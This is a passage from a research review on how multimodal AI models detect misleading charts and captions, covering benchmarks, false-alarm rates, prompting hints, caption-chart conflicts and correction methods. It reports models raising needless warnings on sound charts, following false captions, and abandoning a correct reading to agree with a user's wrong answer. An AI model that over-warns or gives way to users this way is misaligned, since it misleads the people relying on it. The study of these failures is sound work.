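Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, came closer to such pairs by using corrected versions of misleading charts. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They first checked whether the models could read ordinary charts, using new charts and questions that they modelled on the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), a standard test for people. Each model answered 53 questions 120 times, with the answer options in varying order.

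Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each either scored perfectly or beat the human average by more than five percentage points on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude did so on 40. The human averages come from the original VLAT, which has different charts, so the comparison is approximate. All three models did badly at reading a value from a scatterplot, with the best of them right 33% of the time, compared with 85% for people.

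Claude's score is too low because of how the researchers marked it. The prompt asked for a single letter, but Claude often discussed each option, and the marking script then counted the answer as wrong even if Claude had reached the right conclusion. This probably explains why Claude's score on a question about reading a value from a line chart fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, since the example is unlikely to have made Claude unable to read the chart.

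For the test of misleading charts, Seto and colleagues took 2,855 charts from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. They also corrected 285 of the benchmark's charts by editing the underlying code to remove the misleader. The prompt listed 18 misleaders with definitions, asked for all that applied, and told the model to return an empty list if there were none. Listing 18 possible faults is a strong hint, although Seto and colleagues describe their prompting as neutral. This time the model had to answer in a fixed data format, which avoided the marking problem.

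All three models named many misleaders that were not there, according to the labels:

| Model | On 285 corrected charts | Per chart | On 2,855 misleading charts | Per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 250 | 0.88 | 2,291 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 418 | 1.47 | 4,364 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 2.19 | 5,191 | 1.82 |

Each model named about as many absent misleaders on a corrected chart as on a misleading one. These counts don't show what share of charts drew a false alarm, because a model could name several absent misleaders on one chart and none on another. Claude's total implies that it returned an empty list for at least 35 of the 285 corrected charts, but the other two models' totals don't show whether they returned any empty lists.

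The researchers scored each answer with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of misleaders that appear in both the answer and the label by the number that appear in either. If a chart has one misleader, a model scores 1 for naming only that one, 1/3 for naming it along with two others, and 0 for missing it. Claude had a median score of 1 for 21 of the 57 combinations of misleader and chart type, and a median of 0 for 20. Gemini had a median of 1 for two combinations and 0 for ten. Claude gave short lists that were often entirely right or entirely wrong, while Gemini's longer lists more often included the right misleader among several wrong ones.

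When given the list, the models were better than average at identifying reversed scales and worse than average at identifying badly chosen axis ranges, which include truncated axes. Reversed scales also led earlier models to report a false trend more often than any other misleader did. A model may therefore recognise a reversed scale when asked to look for one but overlook it when asked about the trend, although nobody has tested these three models on both tasks with the same charts.

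Some reports counted as false alarms may have been correct. The models' most common false alarm was "Small Size", meaning text or marks too small to read easily, and Seto and colleagues point out that what counts as too small is subjective. A chart may still have small labels after its planted misleader is removed. "Cherry Picking", Claude's most common false alarm, is also hard to rule out, because the chart alone does not show what data its author left out.

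The prompt may also have contributed to the false reports. It included a sample answer to show the required format, and that sample listed two misleaders, "Small Size" and "Cherry Picking". Each model's most frequent false report was one of these two, so the models may have copied the sample when they were unsure. Running the test again with different misleaders in the sample would show how much this contributed.

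The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many absent misleaders a person given the same list would report. Reading charts well did not prevent false alarms. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered more than nine in ten ordinary chart questions correctly, but both named more than one absent misleader per corrected chart.

### What stronger hints change

A hint can raise recall by helping a model tell misleading charts from sound ones, or by making it more likely to flag any chart. Recall alone cannot distinguish these effects. Li and colleagues tested their general warning to web agents only on misleading charts, so their results have the same limitation.

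Early research focused on finding better prompts. In *How Good (or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* (2024), Lo and Qu compared nine prompts, from simple to complex, some with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?* (2024), Alexander and colleagues told GPT-4 models to look for misleading features, defined the errors for them, and found that accuracy varied with the prompting technique. Seto and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that models detect misleaders more accurately with strong guidance. Blasilli and Angelini object that such prompts tell a model what to look for, whereas most people who ask about a chart have no particular fault in mind.

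Comparing prompts on the same charts gives a better idea of what a hint does. Tonglet and colleagues did this with two open models on a separate part of Misviz. Every prompt named the 12 misleaders, but only some defined them or gave examples. In this table, the verdict score is the average of the F1 scores for misleading and sound charts, so flagging everything does not pay:

| Prompt | InternVL3-38B, verdict | InternVL3-38B, exact misleaders | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, verdict | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, exact misleaders |
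|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 54.3% | 29.2% | 61.2% | 15.7% |
| Names and definitions | 58.4% | 25.5% | 62.8% | 23.2% |
| Names, definitions and some examples | 58.5% | 26.6% | 62.0% | 22.1% |

Definitions slightly improved both models' verdicts. They also helped Qwen name the right misleaders but made InternVL worse at it, and the examples barely helped either model. More detail in the prompt therefore doesn't reliably improve explanations. Every prompt included a list, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the list itself had.

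Blasilli and Angelini told the models that a chart was misleading and, in a separate condition, also told them which errors it contained, so the study could test only the models' explanations. The models rated how much each of five rhetorical techniques contributed to the deception, on a scale from 0 to 6. The techniques include the choice of which data to show and the way the chart turns values into sizes, positions and colours. A good explanation should attribute a truncated axis to the way the chart draws values and cherry-picking to the choice of data.

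To measure how much a model's ratings varied between types of error, the researchers took the standard deviation of its average ratings for each technique, then averaged these standard deviations across techniques. Eleven visualisation experts, who knew the errors, scored 0.91. The models scored roughly 0.25 to 0.54 when they knew only that the chart might mislead, and most of them blamed the choice of data whatever the error was. Their average score fell by 0.04 when they were told that the chart did mislead, and rose by about 0.35 when they were told the specific errors. A few models then scored higher than the experts.

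A correct explanation after someone names the error does not show that the model can see it in the chart. A model given the words "truncated axis" in the prompt can attribute the problem to the way the chart is drawn without using the image. Researchers could test this by naming an error that the chart does not contain. A model that relies on the image should respond that the error is absent, rather than explain it as confidently as a real one.

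### Warnings that nobody asked for

None of these studies measures how often a model warns a user under a neutral prompt, such as "What does this chart show?" Even the prompt with the weakest hint mentions that the chart may or may not be misleading and requires the model to decide whether it is.

The high false-alarm rates therefore do not mean that models often give ordinary users false warnings. Without a hint, models probably flag fewer charts, both misleading and accurate, and the main problem could be that they fail to warn users at all. Results for GPT-5.4 give some support for this. It flagged 86% of the misleading tweets when asked for a verdict, but in the web-agent test by Li and colleagues, where the instructions did not mention deception, misleading charts made it fail 55% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the charts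 were different and the agents had no way to issue a warning, but they suggest that the scrutiny a model applies to charts when asked about deception does not carry over to its other work.

The closest existing data are the justifications that models wrote for their answers in the 2025 study by Mahbub and colleagues. In these, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually identified an inverted axis even though the question didn't hint at one. Counting the warnings in the justifications for the misleading and the accurate chart in each pair would give a recall and a false-alarm rate without telling models that a chart might be deceptive. Those rates could still be higher than in ordinary use, because asking a model to justify its answer gives it a reason to inspect the axes.

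## Sound charts with misleading captions or selective data

Inspecting the axes can reveal a truncated or inverted scale, but it doesn't help when the chart is sound and the error is in the caption or the choice of data. Suppose a city starts replacing its street lights in January and later publishes a line chart of burglaries, which fall from 200 in January to 150 in June. The axis starts at zero and every value is right. The caption reads "New street lighting works: burglaries down 25%". A model that reads the chart perfectly will calculate the same 25% fall as the caption. The error is in the word "works", because the chart doesn't show that the lighting caused the fall.

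To refute that claim, a model would need facts from outside the chart. Earlier figures might show that burglaries rise every winter and were also at 150 the previous June, so nothing has changed over the year. Burglaries might also have fallen 25%, from 240 to 180, in a neighbouring city with no new lights. Most of the lights might have come on only in May, after most of the drop. Or the police might have started recording burglaries differently in March.

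Real posts follow the same pattern. Lisnic and colleagues reproduce a Mexican government chart of COVID-19 cases with notes someone had added crediting ivermectin for the drop in early 2021. Clinical trials had not shown that the drug worked against COVID-19.

### How often captions mislead in real posts

In the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues studied, reasoning errors were the main problem. Design violations were about as common in posts with reasoning errors (11%) as in posts without them (13%), so a tool that checked only chart design would miss nearly nine in ten of the posts with faulty reasoning.

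Of the posts that argued for an opinion, 45% made an unsupported causal claim, 37% cherry-picked data and 29% relied on an arbitrary threshold, and some did more than one of these. One post, for example, used an arbitrary threshold to argue that COVID-19 was not a serious problem because it caused "only" 1 in 23 deaths in the UK. Most of the charts in opinion posts (58%) were screenshots from reputable sources such as governments and news outlets. Lisnic and colleagues call such charts "vulnerable visualizations" because they are accurate but leave out context that would prevent a misleading interpretation.

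Captions also strongly affect people. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which readers usually remembered the message of a slanted title, even when it contradicted the chart's data.

### Whether models identify the error in a caption

Few benchmarks cover these errors. Tonglet and colleagues left them out of Misviz because they deceive only in combination with a specific claim. Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, included both kinds of error in a benchmark of 3,015 charts with captions:

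| | Sound caption | Misleading caption |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound chart** | 611 pairs from a Reddit forum for attractive graphics | 793 real COVID-19 posts |
| **Misleading chart** | 1,110 pairs from COVID-19 posts and a Reddit forum for ugly graphics | 501 charts from COVID-19 posts, with new captions by the researchers |

The COVID-19 posts come from the collection by Lisnic and colleagues. The researchers tested eight models from 2025: three Gemini models, two GPT-5 models and three open Qwen models. Each model saw every pair twice, once with definitions of seven reasoning errors and once with definitions of seven design violations. It listed the errors that applied or answered "None". The prompt described the errors as ways people spread misinformation. This is a strong hint, but more neutral wording barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's results.

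All eight models did worse on misleading captions than on misleading charts. When only the chart was misleading, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.69 and GPT-5 had 0.67. When only the caption was misleading, they scored 0.50 and 0.53, respectively. These averages give more weight to common errors, which raises the chart scores because dual axes are both common and easy to spot. But the gap remains when every type of error counts equally, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.59 on charts and 0.32 on captions.

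Extra training on chart questions did not help Qwen2.5-VL. A version with this training scored 0.17 on misleading captions, compared with 0.22 for the standard version.

The scores for individual reasoning errors, across the whole benchmark, varied widely:

| Reasoning error | What the caption does | Gemini 3 Pro, F1 | GPT-5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Treats a correlation as cause and effect | 0.71 | 0.68 |
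| Arbitrary threshold | Judges the data against an unjustified cutoff | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Cherry-picking | Relies on selected data and ignores the rest | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Data validity | Casts doubt on the data without evidence | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Misrepresented studies | Exaggerates or selectively cites research | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Statistical nuance | Ignores baselines, control groups or uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.13 |
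| Misread chart | Gets the values or trends wrong | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Among design violations, both models scored 0.89 on dual axes, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 on inverted axes and GPT-5 only 0.15.

Lalai and colleagues suggest that models do best on errors with recognisable wording, such as explicit cause-and-effect language. The results for arbitrary thresholds support this. Gemini 3 Pro identified 79% of these errors in captions the researchers wrote, but only 9% in real posts. For GPT-5, the figures were 93% and 16%. The researchers wrote their captions to contain specific errors, so they probably made the thresholds more obvious. One real post in the benchmark mentions that the country has 56 million people, says the virus is "just gone" and calls for an end to lockdown, but never states a threshold, so a reader has to infer one. The overall scores for this error therefore overstate how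 well the models would do on real posts.

The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Only about 26 captions contain a misreading of the chart, so even a modest number of false alarms outnumbers the correct answers. GPT-5 reported a statistical nuance error in about 60% of all pairs, although only 4% had that label. The labels may be too narrow, because the definition of this error includes failing to compare the data with a control group or baseline, and many unsupported causal claims have that fault too.

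### False alarms on sound captions

The next table compares the models' results on the 793 real posts with misleading captions and the 611 sound pairs. The last two columns show how often a model found an error in a sound pair:

| Model | Named at least one correct error | Named exactly the correct errors | False alarm about the caption | False alarm about the caption or chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
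| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 11% | 17% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 6% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 2% | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 1% | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 0% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 60% | 12% | 38% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28% | 1% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained on charts | 24% | 2% | 23% | 38% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance between catching caption errors and avoiding false alarms. It missed more errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised about a third as many false alarms. Most of its false alarms were about the drawing, often that the chart's colours or symbols were unclear. The two small Qwen models raised few false alarms mainly because they reported few errors of any kind.

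These figures may overstate how well models distinguish misleading captions from sound ones. The misleading captions all come from arguments about COVID-19, while the sound ones come from a forum for sharing graphics on many subjects. A model could therefore get some answers right by labeling arguments about COVID-19 as misleading.

### When the text contradicts the chart

The street-lighting caption goes beyond the chart without contradicting it. If the caption instead said that burglaries had fallen by half, a model could find the error by reading the chart's values. Tests of this simpler problem show whether models rely on the text or the chart.

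*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei et al., 2026) introduced SciFigBench, a set of 250 bar, line and pie charts from research papers. For 100 of them, GPT-4o rewrote the caption, keeping about 70% of it accurate and adding two or three false claims. Most of these were about secondary details, such as a value that was 20–40% off or two categories in the wrong order. The models then described each chart, with the altered caption as context. Each model was scored on the false claims its descriptions addressed, by the share where it followed the chart rather than the caption.

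The researchers also asked three kinds of misleading question about all 250 figures. One kind assumed a wrong value, such as about 20 errors for a method when the chart showed 14. Another referred to something absent from the figure, such as a benchmark line. The third asked for information the figure could not provide, such as statistical significance. An answer scored 1 for rejecting the premise or saying the information was missing, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with the question.

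| Model | False caption | Wrong value | Absent element | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
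| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The two strongest models usually followed the chart when the caption was wrong, while Phi-4 almost always followed the caption. GPT-4o both wrote the false captions and judged the answers, which could have biased the scores, but GPT-5.2's caption score stayed at 0.89 when another model wrote the captions. The caption score measures only whether a model gives the right value, so a description can get full credit without telling the user that the caption is wrong.

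The wrong-value questions come closest to a user asserting a false reading of a chart. GPT-5.2 did worse on these than on false captions, although the two scores use different scales. The user in this test asks only once. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes a further failure, in which a model works out the right answer from an image, then switches to the user's wrong answer without citing any new visual evidence. No published test appears to measure how often this happens when a user keeps insisting on a false reading of a chart.

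A false claim can also appear in the model's own reasoning. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false chart value at the start of the reasoning text of ten open models. On questions the models could otherwise answer, they reached the right answer 69% of the time on average and gave the answer implied by the false value 20% of the time. Gemma 4 26B recovered in 98.5% of cases and ERNIE-4.5-VL in only 39%. In the wider study, which also used photographs and mathematics problems, moving the false statement into the user's message made some models more likely to recover and others less, so a model's resistance to errors in its own reasoning is a poor guide to its resistance to a user's errors.

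Whether models favor text or images can depend on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported different answers, then made either the chart or the report harder to read. Six open models moved away from a blurred chart more than from a garbled report. When given one arithmetic problem in an image and a different one in text, five of the six did the opposite. The chart prompt told the models that the sources conflicted, so the chart experiment doesn't test whether they would notice a conflict themselves.

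### What a model can say about missing data

A model that sees only a chart and its caption cannot identify what the author left out, such as the fact that burglaries also stood at 150 the previous June. Without such evidence, it would be unfair to accuse the city of cherry-picking. Some errors in the benchmark by Lalai and colleagues also require outside knowledge to detect, such as what a scientific study found. The researchers note that models with search tools might do better on those.

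But a model can object to a claim without knowing the missing facts. Lisnic and colleagues describe most misleading posts as weak inductive arguments, in which true observations support the conclusion only if an unstated assumption holds. The street-lighting caption assumes that burglaries would not have fallen anyway. A model could answer, "Burglaries fell by 25%, but the chart covers only six months and doesn't compare them with earlier years or other cities, so it doesn't show that the lighting caused the fall." The user can check the whole answer against the chart. People already make objections of this kind. In *'Yeah, this graph doesn't show that'*, Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024) found that posts with misleading charts attracted more replies pointing out fallacies and caveats than posts with accurate ones.

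Sometimes the chart contains the relevant caveat. In one post from the COVID-19 collection, the argument against vaccination was that highly vaccinated Iceland had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria. The chart included a note that limited testing affected the figures, and Iceland was testing over 200 times as many people per capita as Nigeria. A model could have used the note to question the comparison without knowing either country's testing rate.

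The SciFigBench results suggest that models can often recognise missing information when a question asks for it. Even Gemma 3, which accepted most false premises, scored 0.93 on those questions. But when the researchers blurred a label beyond recovery and asked what it said, only 8% of GPT-5.2's answers acknowledged that the label was unreadable, compared with 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The street-lighting caption is also a harder test, because it supplies a conclusion and the model must work out what evidence is missing.

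The main risk is that models will add the same caveat to everything, since every chart leaves something out. The caveat is useful when the caption makes a claim that depends on the missing data, such as "New street lighting works", but not when it only describes the chart, as in "Burglaries fell by 25% between January and June". The statistical-nuance results offer some evidence that models can make this distinction. Gemini 3 Pro reported a statistical-nuance error in 62% of real posts that had misleading captions but were not labelled with that error, compared with 8% of sound pairs. For GPT-5, the rates were 91% and 31%. Because the two groups differ in subject and source, a better test would show models the same chart with each of the two burglary captions and count how often they object to each.

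## How a model can recover the correct reading

When a caption depends on missing data, a model can only object that there isn't enough evidence. A design violation is usually easier to correct, because the chart still contains the right values. In the sales chart whose axis starts at 45, a model that reads both bars against the axis gets 50 and 55 and can work out that sales rose by 10%. Researchers have tried several ways to make models use those values instead of the heights of the bars. Most involve data extraction, in which a model turns the chart image back into a table or structured description before answering.

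### Six methods on the same questions

Tonglet and colleagues compared six methods that need no retraining. They tried them with three open models from 2024, on the same misleading and sound charts as in their accuracy test. Applied to the sales chart, the methods would work like this:

| Method | What the answering model receives |
|---|---|
| Warning | The chart and a note that its axis is truncated |
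| Axes | The chart and its axis labels as text |
| Table | The chart and a table with the values 50 and 55 |
| Table and axes | The chart, the table and the axis labels |
| Table only | The table without the chart |
| Redrawing | A new bar chart of 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at zero |

In the last two methods, a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B, does part of the work. It either answers the question from the table or writes the code for the new chart. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on misleading charts, followed by the percentage on sound ones:

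| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 48.4 | 24.5 / 56.5 | 23.8 / 57.3 |
| Warning | 23.1 / 50.8 | 29.4 / 55.7 | 24.5 / 57.3 |
| Axes | 21.7 / 48.4 | 28.0 / 51.6 | 23.8 / 56.5 |
| Table | 28.0 / 50.0 | 21.0 / 46.8 | 25.9 / 50.8 |
| Table and axes | 28.0 / 47.6 | 23.8 / 49.2 | 25.2 / 54.8 |
| Table only | 42.0 / 41.1 | 39.9 / 47.6 | 44.1 / 52.4 |
| Redrawing | 32.2 / 46.0 | 39.2 / 53.2 | 25.9 / 52.4 |

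Answering from the table alone raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points, but two models did significantly worse on sound charts, by up to 8.5 points. (The paper's starting scores vary slightly between tables, so differences calculated from the figures above can be up to a point away from these.) Redrawing the chart significantly improved two models' accuracy on misleading charts, by about 10 and 15 points, without a significant loss on sound charts. The other four methods made no significant difference on misleading charts.

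The table helped much more without the chart than alongside it. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the image than on the text. The results for axes support this. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the models extracted the axes correctly from 20 to 25, but for at least half of the sample they had the right axes and still answered incorrectly. A model can evidently list the labels 45, 50 and 55 and then compare the heights of the bars anyway. The warning had little effect, even though it named the chart's misleading feature, which an ordinary user would not know.

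A model that answers from the table alone can give the 10% rise in sales, but it cannot warn the user that the axis starts at 45, because its input does not include the axis. The most effective of the six methods therefore corrects the reading without flagging the misleader. Doing both would require another step that compares the table with the original chart.

Redrawing relies on the default settings of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, which draw axes the usual way up and space their ticks evenly. The defaults also start bars at zero, but they fit the axis of a line chart to its data, so a truncated line chart may still be truncated after redrawing. The method doesn't cover maps, and if the code fails, the model is given the original chart again. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, only 11 to 13 of the new charts had both the right design and the right values.

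### Errors in the extracted table

Most of the faulty redrawings had wrong values, which came from the extracted table. The researchers checked InternVL2.5-8B's tables by hand and found that the model extracted the right table from 17 of 21 charts with truncated axes, where it only has to line up the top of each bar with the axis. It succeeded with 1 of 12 charts with 3D effects and none of the eight with dual axes. In one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left axis and then switched to the right axis for the final year. It also succeeded with only 4 of 26 charts with inverted axes, the misleader that most consistently led models to report a false trend.

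Extracting a table first may also reduce a stronger model's overall accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from tables that GPT-5 mini had extracted, accuracy was 9.1 points lower on misleading charts and 20.1 points lower on sound ones than when GPT-5 mini answered from the charts. Much of this loss probably came from handing the question to a weaker model, and letting GPT-5 mini answer from its own tables would be a fairer test. Handing the question to Qwen2.5-7B helped ChartGemma, a small model that extracts tables well but reasons poorly, raising accuracy by 27.3 points on misleading charts and 23.4 on sound ones. The similar gains on both kinds of chart suggest that most of the improvement came from better reasoning, not from removing misleaders.

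Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, retested both methods with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 305 questions from the Misleading ChartQA benchmark. Answering from the table raised accuracy only from 45.6% to 49.2%, and redrawing the chart lowered it to 44.3%. With the table, the model chose the option that the misleader suggests in 29.5% of cases, down from 40.0%, but mistakes in reading the data offset most of that improvement, raising its other errors from 14.4% to 21.3%.

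### A description alongside the chart

In their 2026 study, Mahbub and colleagues combined data extracted from the chart with the original image. A model first writes a structured description of the chart, including its type, data values, axis ranges and whether it is two- or three-dimensional. It then answers the question using both the description and the chart. For the sales chart, the description would list the values 50 and 55 and an axis that starts at 45.

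The prompt contains no warning that the chart may mislead, but the format has an optional "visual warnings" field where the model can record anything unusual. Models often used it to report truncated or inverted axes.

The method lowered the Deception Score, the average error that a misleading chart adds on a seven-point scale, for eight of ten models:

| Model | Chart only | Description and chart |
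|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative improvement, 76%, but it had little added error to begin with. Over 800 pairs, its added error fell by a total of about 60 steps on the answer scale, compared with about 200 for GPT-4o. Added error rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 2B, but only by about 20 steps each, which could be chance variation between runs.

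The researchers published results by misleader for two models. On inverted axes, GPT-4o's score fell from 1.97 to 1.35 and Qwen3-VL 32B's fell from 2.11 to 0.95, so both still made large errors. On truncated axes, GPT-4o improved from 0.38 to 0.22, but Qwen3-VL 32B got worse, from 0.15 to 0.30.

To find out why the method fails, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 50 misleading charts and found two recurring problems. Sometimes the description records the misleader, but the model doesn't use it when answering. Both models noted the inverted axis in one chart, for example, but only Pro then reported the rising trend. At other times, the description contains wrong values. Both models noted the truncated axis in one chart, but Flash misread the value for the Russian Federation and answered incorrectly. For the sales chart, more accurate extraction would help a model that recorded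 60 instead of 55, but not one that wrote "axis starts at 45" and still answered that sales doubled.

The scores also don't show how the method affects clean charts. The Deception Score is the error on the misleading chart minus the error on the clean one, so it falls if a model gets worse at clean charts. Suppose a model's average error is 1.5 on misleading charts and 1.0 on clean ones, for a score of 0.5. If the description raised the error on clean charts to 1.2 and changed nothing else, the score would improve to 0.3. The published comparison of the two methods gives only the difference between the errors, so readers can't tell whether the description made models worse at clean charts.

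### Telling the model what to look for

Other methods have the model search explicitly for misleaders. Chen and colleagues tested one such method on their Misleading ChartQA benchmark. The model first examines the chart without the question, using a checklist of components that are often faulty, and gives the coordinates of any misleading regions. A script draws boxes around those regions. The model then answers the question using the original chart, the marked copy and its own explanations.

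The gains were mostly small. OpenAI's o1 improved from 34.4% to 42.7%, but asking it to reason step by step had alone raised its accuracy to 38.1%. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, went from 48.0% to 48.8%, and a few small models did much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.3% because it made fewer unrelated mistakes, but it chose the misleader's option more often (35.9% of the time, up from 29.5%). In more than half of the failures the researchers inspected, the model had marked the wrong region. When models marked the right region and explained it, they still answered a third of the questions incorrectly.

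ChartCynics, the system in *Navigating the Mirage*, divides the work further. One path inspects the drawing. A detector crops the title, legend and axes, and a model checks the crops against a list of known misleaders without seeing the question. The model then writes a diagnosis, such as "the axis starts at 45", and an instruction, such as "ignore the heights of the bars and read the values". A second path extracts the chart's text and numbers, giving more weight to numbers printed on the bars than to those inferred from the axis.

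A final model combines the two paths in five steps. It restates the instruction, matches the numbers to the question, names the misleader and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. Finally, it explains why the answer suggested by the drawing is wrong. The system improved all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested without further training:

| Model | Correct, chart only | Correct, ChartCynics | Misleader's option, chart only | Misleader's option, ChartCynics |
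|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.6% | 60.7% | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| o4-mini | 55.1% | 71.8% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% | 81.3% | 19.3% | 9.5% |

The gain for Qwen3-VL-8B may be smaller than it appears. In a separate comparison of the system's parts, the model scored 52.1% when given only the chart and chose the misleader's option 27.2% of the time. Against that baseline, ChartCynics raised accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 15 and reduced choices of the misleader's option by only 3 points. Close-ups alone raised accuracy to 57.4%, seemingly by helping the model read the chart, but did not change how often it chose the misleader's option.

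These methods also rely on assumptions that the two-stage description does not make. Chen's checklist and the list in ChartCynics cover known types of misleader, so both may miss an unfamiliar one. The final step in ChartCynics assumes that the drawing suggests a wrong answer. If the chart is sound, the drawing suggests the right answer, and the model would have to recognise that there is nothing to reject.

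### Training a model to resist misleaders

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to do the final step of ChartCynics. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote 5,238 examples of reasoning about 2,619 training questions. Its input included the charts' underlying data and the option that the misleader would lead a reader to choose, but it had to justify each answer using only what was visible in the chart. Training on these examples raised accuracy from 60.7% to 68.5%.

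The next stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation. The model generated eight answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score depended partly on whether the numbers in the reasoning followed the same order as the true data, and whether the model described the misleader correctly. A correct final answer added 1 point, and choosing the misleader's option subtracted 2. Accuracy rose to 74.4%, and the model chose the misleader's option only 11.2% of the time.

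The penalty encourages a model to reject the answer that the drawing suggests, even when that answer is probably right. Suppose a model is choosing between the suggested answer and one alternative, and assigns probability p to the first. If an ordinary wrong answer scores zero, the suggested answer has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), and the alternative has an expected score of 1 − p. The suggested answer is the better choice only if p is above 75%. This suits a benchmark in which every chart misleads, but it could make a model reject correct readings of sound charts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the trained version on sound charts.

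The trained model also scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without ChartCynics, but this compares a whole system, whose data path uses GPT-4o, with a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81.3% with the same system and no training. The training and test questions both come from Misleading ChartQA, which GPT-4o expanded from a small set of expert questions, so many test questions may closely resemble the training questions. On 110 charts from other studies, the full system scored 64.5%, compared with 35.5% for the original model. That is better evidence of general improvement, although some of those charts come from CALVI, one of the tests consulted in creating Misleading ChartQA.

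Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied visual reasoning more generally in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They found that reinforcement learning can raise a model's benchmark accuracy while making its written reasoning less reliable. A model trained this way to read charts could therefore give more correct answers without explaining any better what is wrong with a chart.

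### Misleaders that remain in a correct table

Perfect extraction would still leave some misleaders in place. If the sales chart leaves out an earlier year in which sales were 70, the extracted table contains the correct values 50 and 55 and still supports the claim that sales are growing. Redrawing the chart with an axis from zero would make the same selective comparison look more trustworthy. InternVL2.5-8B extracted the right table from four of the six cherry-picked charts in the test by Tonglet and colleagues, but even a correct table lacks the data that the chart left out.

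Uncertainty can be lost in the same way. If 50 and 55 were estimates from a sample of shops, each with a margin of error of 6, the rise might not be real, but a table extracted from a chart without error bars would not show those margins. The omission is also hard to detect from the chart alone. Seto and colleagues left hidden uncertainty and missing data out of their detection test because the charts did not look misleading without the accompanying questions, and because experts disagree on when a chart should show uncertainty.

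The best answer in such cases is often that the chart doesn't provide enough information. ChartCynics allows this answer in its fourth step. But a model can give this answer correctly without understanding the problem. Tonglet and colleagues found that models answering from tables sometimes correctly chose "not enough information" only because extraction had lost or garbled some values.

Other misleaders also carry over to the table. If a chart suggests a decline by listing months out of order, the table will usually keep that order. Sorting the rows by date would fix this, but the model has to recognise that the order matters.

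### What the methods cost on sound charts

A method that helps with misleading charts can still reduce overall accuracy if most uploaded charts are sound. For the three models that Tonglet and colleagues tested, answering from the table alone raises overall accuracy only if more than about 19%, 27% or 37% of the charts are misleading, depending on the model. Only about 12% of the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues examined had design violations. At that rate, the method would lower overall accuracy for all three models.

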